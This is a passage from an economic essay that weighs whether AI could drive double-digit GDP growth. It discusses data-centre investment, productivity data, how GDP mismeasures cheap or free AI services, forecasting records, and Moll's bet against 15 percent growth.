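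Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy. Wages are likely to fall more gradually, rich people keep finding new things to want, and governments would respond before output collapsed. For example, a public investment fund like Alaska's could give everyone a share of the profits from capital. But Imas expects weak demand to push growth toward the lower end of current forecasts. There is no sign of weak demand yet. In 2026 spending on data centres was raising demand, and Carollo and colleagues found that it raised prices enough to lift overall inflation.

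### Cyber attacks and automated research

Cyber damage would have to be enormous to prevent double-digit growth by itself. An attack that stopped a tenth of the economy for a month would reduce that year's GDP by about 0.8 percent. Indirect effects could be larger, since a serious attack might lead governments and firms to restrict AI for years. As Jones argued, an attacker needs to break only one weak link, so the damage could also come before most of the benefits.

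The fifth assumption is that technology will progress explosively because AI automates research. It is the least certain, because AI models in autumn 2026 were far from inventing a good training method unaided. But Moll and Imas may go too far when they treat it as necessary. GATE does not model research on general technology but still produces growth above 20 percent, and in the Institute's extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Automation and investment alone could produce a few years of double-digit growth, provided AI itself kept improving. For growth to stay in double digits after most work was automated, either research would have to be much faster or AI capital would have to repay its cost very quickly.

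### What the national accounts show

The clearest effect of AI on GDP so far comes from building data centres, not from using AI. According to Wachter and Wachter, AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points, or about a fifth, of the 2.2 percent growth in American GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a much higher Business Today figure of 1.39 points over the four quarters to September 2026.

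Spending grew quickly between those dates, but how imports are counted can also change the answer. If an American company spends $100 million on servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the United States produced the servers. Soto and colleagues find that in some quarters, imports of computers and parts cancelled much of the apparent contribution to growth.

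Productivity has improved too. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco report that output grew about 2.5 percent a year over three years while employment growth slowed to almost zero. By the end of that period, output per worker must therefore have been growing by nearly 2.5 percent a year, slightly faster than in the digital wave around 2000.

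Carollo and colleagues attribute little of this improvement to AI, but the March 2026 update to Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports signs of gains from AI in official data that statisticians had just revised sharply upward.

The amount of work AI does supports Carollo and colleagues' view. If output per worker would otherwise have grown by 1.5 percent a year, the extra percentage point a year adds up to about 3 percent over three years. The cost-saving formula implies that AI adds 0.25 percent to TFP by mid-2026, or about 0.4 percent to output per worker once capital has adjusted. That would explain about a seventh of that 3 percent.

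Differences between industries also show little sign that AI is already having a large effect on productivity. Soto and colleagues divide industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, has the fastest productivity growth. But its productivity has grown faster than that of the other groups for years, and the trends in all three have stayed fairly steady. If AI were already having a large effect, the gap should have widened.

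One reason not to read too much into these data is that firms that reorganise around a new technology often look less productive at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company with 100 employees has 10 of them spend a year preparing its data for AI. The company sells 10 percent less, and its accounts record little of the new system as investment, so its measured productivity falls even though it is building something valuable.

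The other reason is that AI may raise output in ways that a count of cheaper tasks leaves out. The executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed attributed their gains mainly to innovation and higher demand, rather than cost cutting. They also reported larger gains than the researchers could find in the firms' measured output, so some of the reported gains may reflect optimism.

### Why GDP can miss cheaper services

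GDP adds up what people pay for final goods and services, then corrects for changes in price. The correction is difficult when quality changes quickly. Suppose a translation agency halves its prices and translates twice as many documents, so its revenue stays the same. Statisticians record that output has doubled if they have a good price index for translation, but may record no growth if they don't.

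*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tries to make this correction for AI itself. It estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. To work out how much more AI that money bought, it starts with the price per token of the cheapest model at each level of ability, which fell 35-fold a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a given amount of AI work fell 16-fold. Since spending rose about 2.4-fold a year, the amount of AI work that customers bought rose 39-fold a year. Adding research and training, which improved more slowly, gives growth of more than 2,000 percent a year.

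Even if the estimate is right, very little of this growth would appear in GDP. Most AI is an intermediate good, meaning firms use it up in making something else. If a law firm pays $100 for AI and sells a contract for $1,000, only the $1,000 counts toward GDP. If the firm later uses 39 times as much AI and sells the same contract for the same price, GDP doesn't change.

By a rough calculation, a correction could have added at most about 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth. AI computing averaged about 0.5 percent of GDP across 2024 and 2025, and the calculation assumes that all of it was final output and grew 21-fold in a year (0.005 × the natural logarithm of 21). The true figure must be much smaller, because only part of AI output is final. Research and training, which Korinek and McKelvey assume use about half of the computing, could count as investment.

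Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output may also be too high. It relies on a 16-fold annual fall in price, which is faster than the five- to tenfold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for completing benchmarks. Korinek and McKelvey also acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not bring a matching increase in economic value. Nor does value rise in proportion to the amount of text, since receiving 39 times as many words from a chatbot does not make someone 39 times better informed.

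Free services create a different problem. If someone asks a free chatbot a legal question instead of paying a lawyer $200, GDP falls by $200 unless the person spends the money on something else. The person still gets an answer, but the accounts record only what people buy and sell. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) similarly argues that each dollar buys more computing as chips improve, but the market transaction shows only the dollar spent.

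Statisticians have missed new products before. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, who found that the official index overstated American telephone price inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones.

Poor measurement is therefore a good reason to expect AI's benefits to be larger than GDP shows, but it doesn't make double-digit GDP growth more likely, because those forecasts are about official GDP. If much of AI's value reaches people through free or very cheap services, their lives could improve quickly while measured growth stays at 3 or 4 percent.

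### Two forecasting records

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Forecasters with strong track records had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was bolder than most. He predicted that models would solve 32 percent of its problems by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September. AI experts did better than the general public and professional forecasters but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

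Forecasts that AI would soon transform GDP have no comparable record of success. GATE's default simulation shows 23 percent growth in 2027, but there was no sign of growth near that rate in late 2026. Economists who expected small effects in the first few years have so far been right.

This supports their case less than it may seem to, because most of the models make similar projections for the early years. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios barely differ until 2027, and hyperbolic growth can look ordinary for much longer. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of American GDP. If it tripled every year, it would reach about 8 percent by mid-2029. Much of that would replace other spending, but the effect would no longer be hard to see.

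According to the newsletter *Import AI 459*, people who work in AI feel that the economy cannot stay normal given what the technology can do. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks American GDP could reach that level in singularity-like conditions. That is close to GDP in the Institute's extreme scenario, which is 32 percent above a path that reaches $33.5 trillion, or about $44.2 trillion. By contrast, about 80 percent of each group in a Forecasting Research Institute survey thought the world would still be much the same at the end of 2030.

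Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two sides still disagree because they start with different beliefs about the world, rather than about AI. Todd's results should move sceptics toward expecting more capable AI sooner. But Moll and Imas mainly doubt that hospitals, builders and government offices will change quickly, and the results provide much less evidence about that.

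### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 Moll offered to bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033.

| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
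| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The rise is measured from the highest level that GDP per person had reached by a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. For example, if GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104, the bet would count a rise of 4 percent rather than almost 16 percent. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and if MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

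The bet may have grown since. In November, EconoTimes reported a summary by the economist Arnold Kling in which Moll risks $80,000 to win $20,000, and Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side. The economist Robin Hanson takes the other side. Moll's doubled stake could reflect a second bet of the same size against Patel.

Odds of four to one imply a 20 percent chance of fast growth, but this is not a precise measure of what either side believes. The fast-growth side would win only in a much richer world, where $40,000 would probably matter less to it. Someone who takes that side for the money alone should therefore think the chance is above 20 percent. Moll's side could accept these odds even if it thought the chance was slightly above 20 percent, because it would lose only in a world where it could more easily afford to pay.

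MacAskill's side would win the bet under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which the economy grows by 16.6 percent in the final year. Growth per person would fall below 15 percent only if the population grew by more than 1.4 percent. Growth would fall far short in the institute's substantial scenario and in the economist Gad Levanon's forecast, also reported by EconoTimes, of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. If the economy grew by 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win the bet even though he and Imas would have been wrong about double-digit growth.
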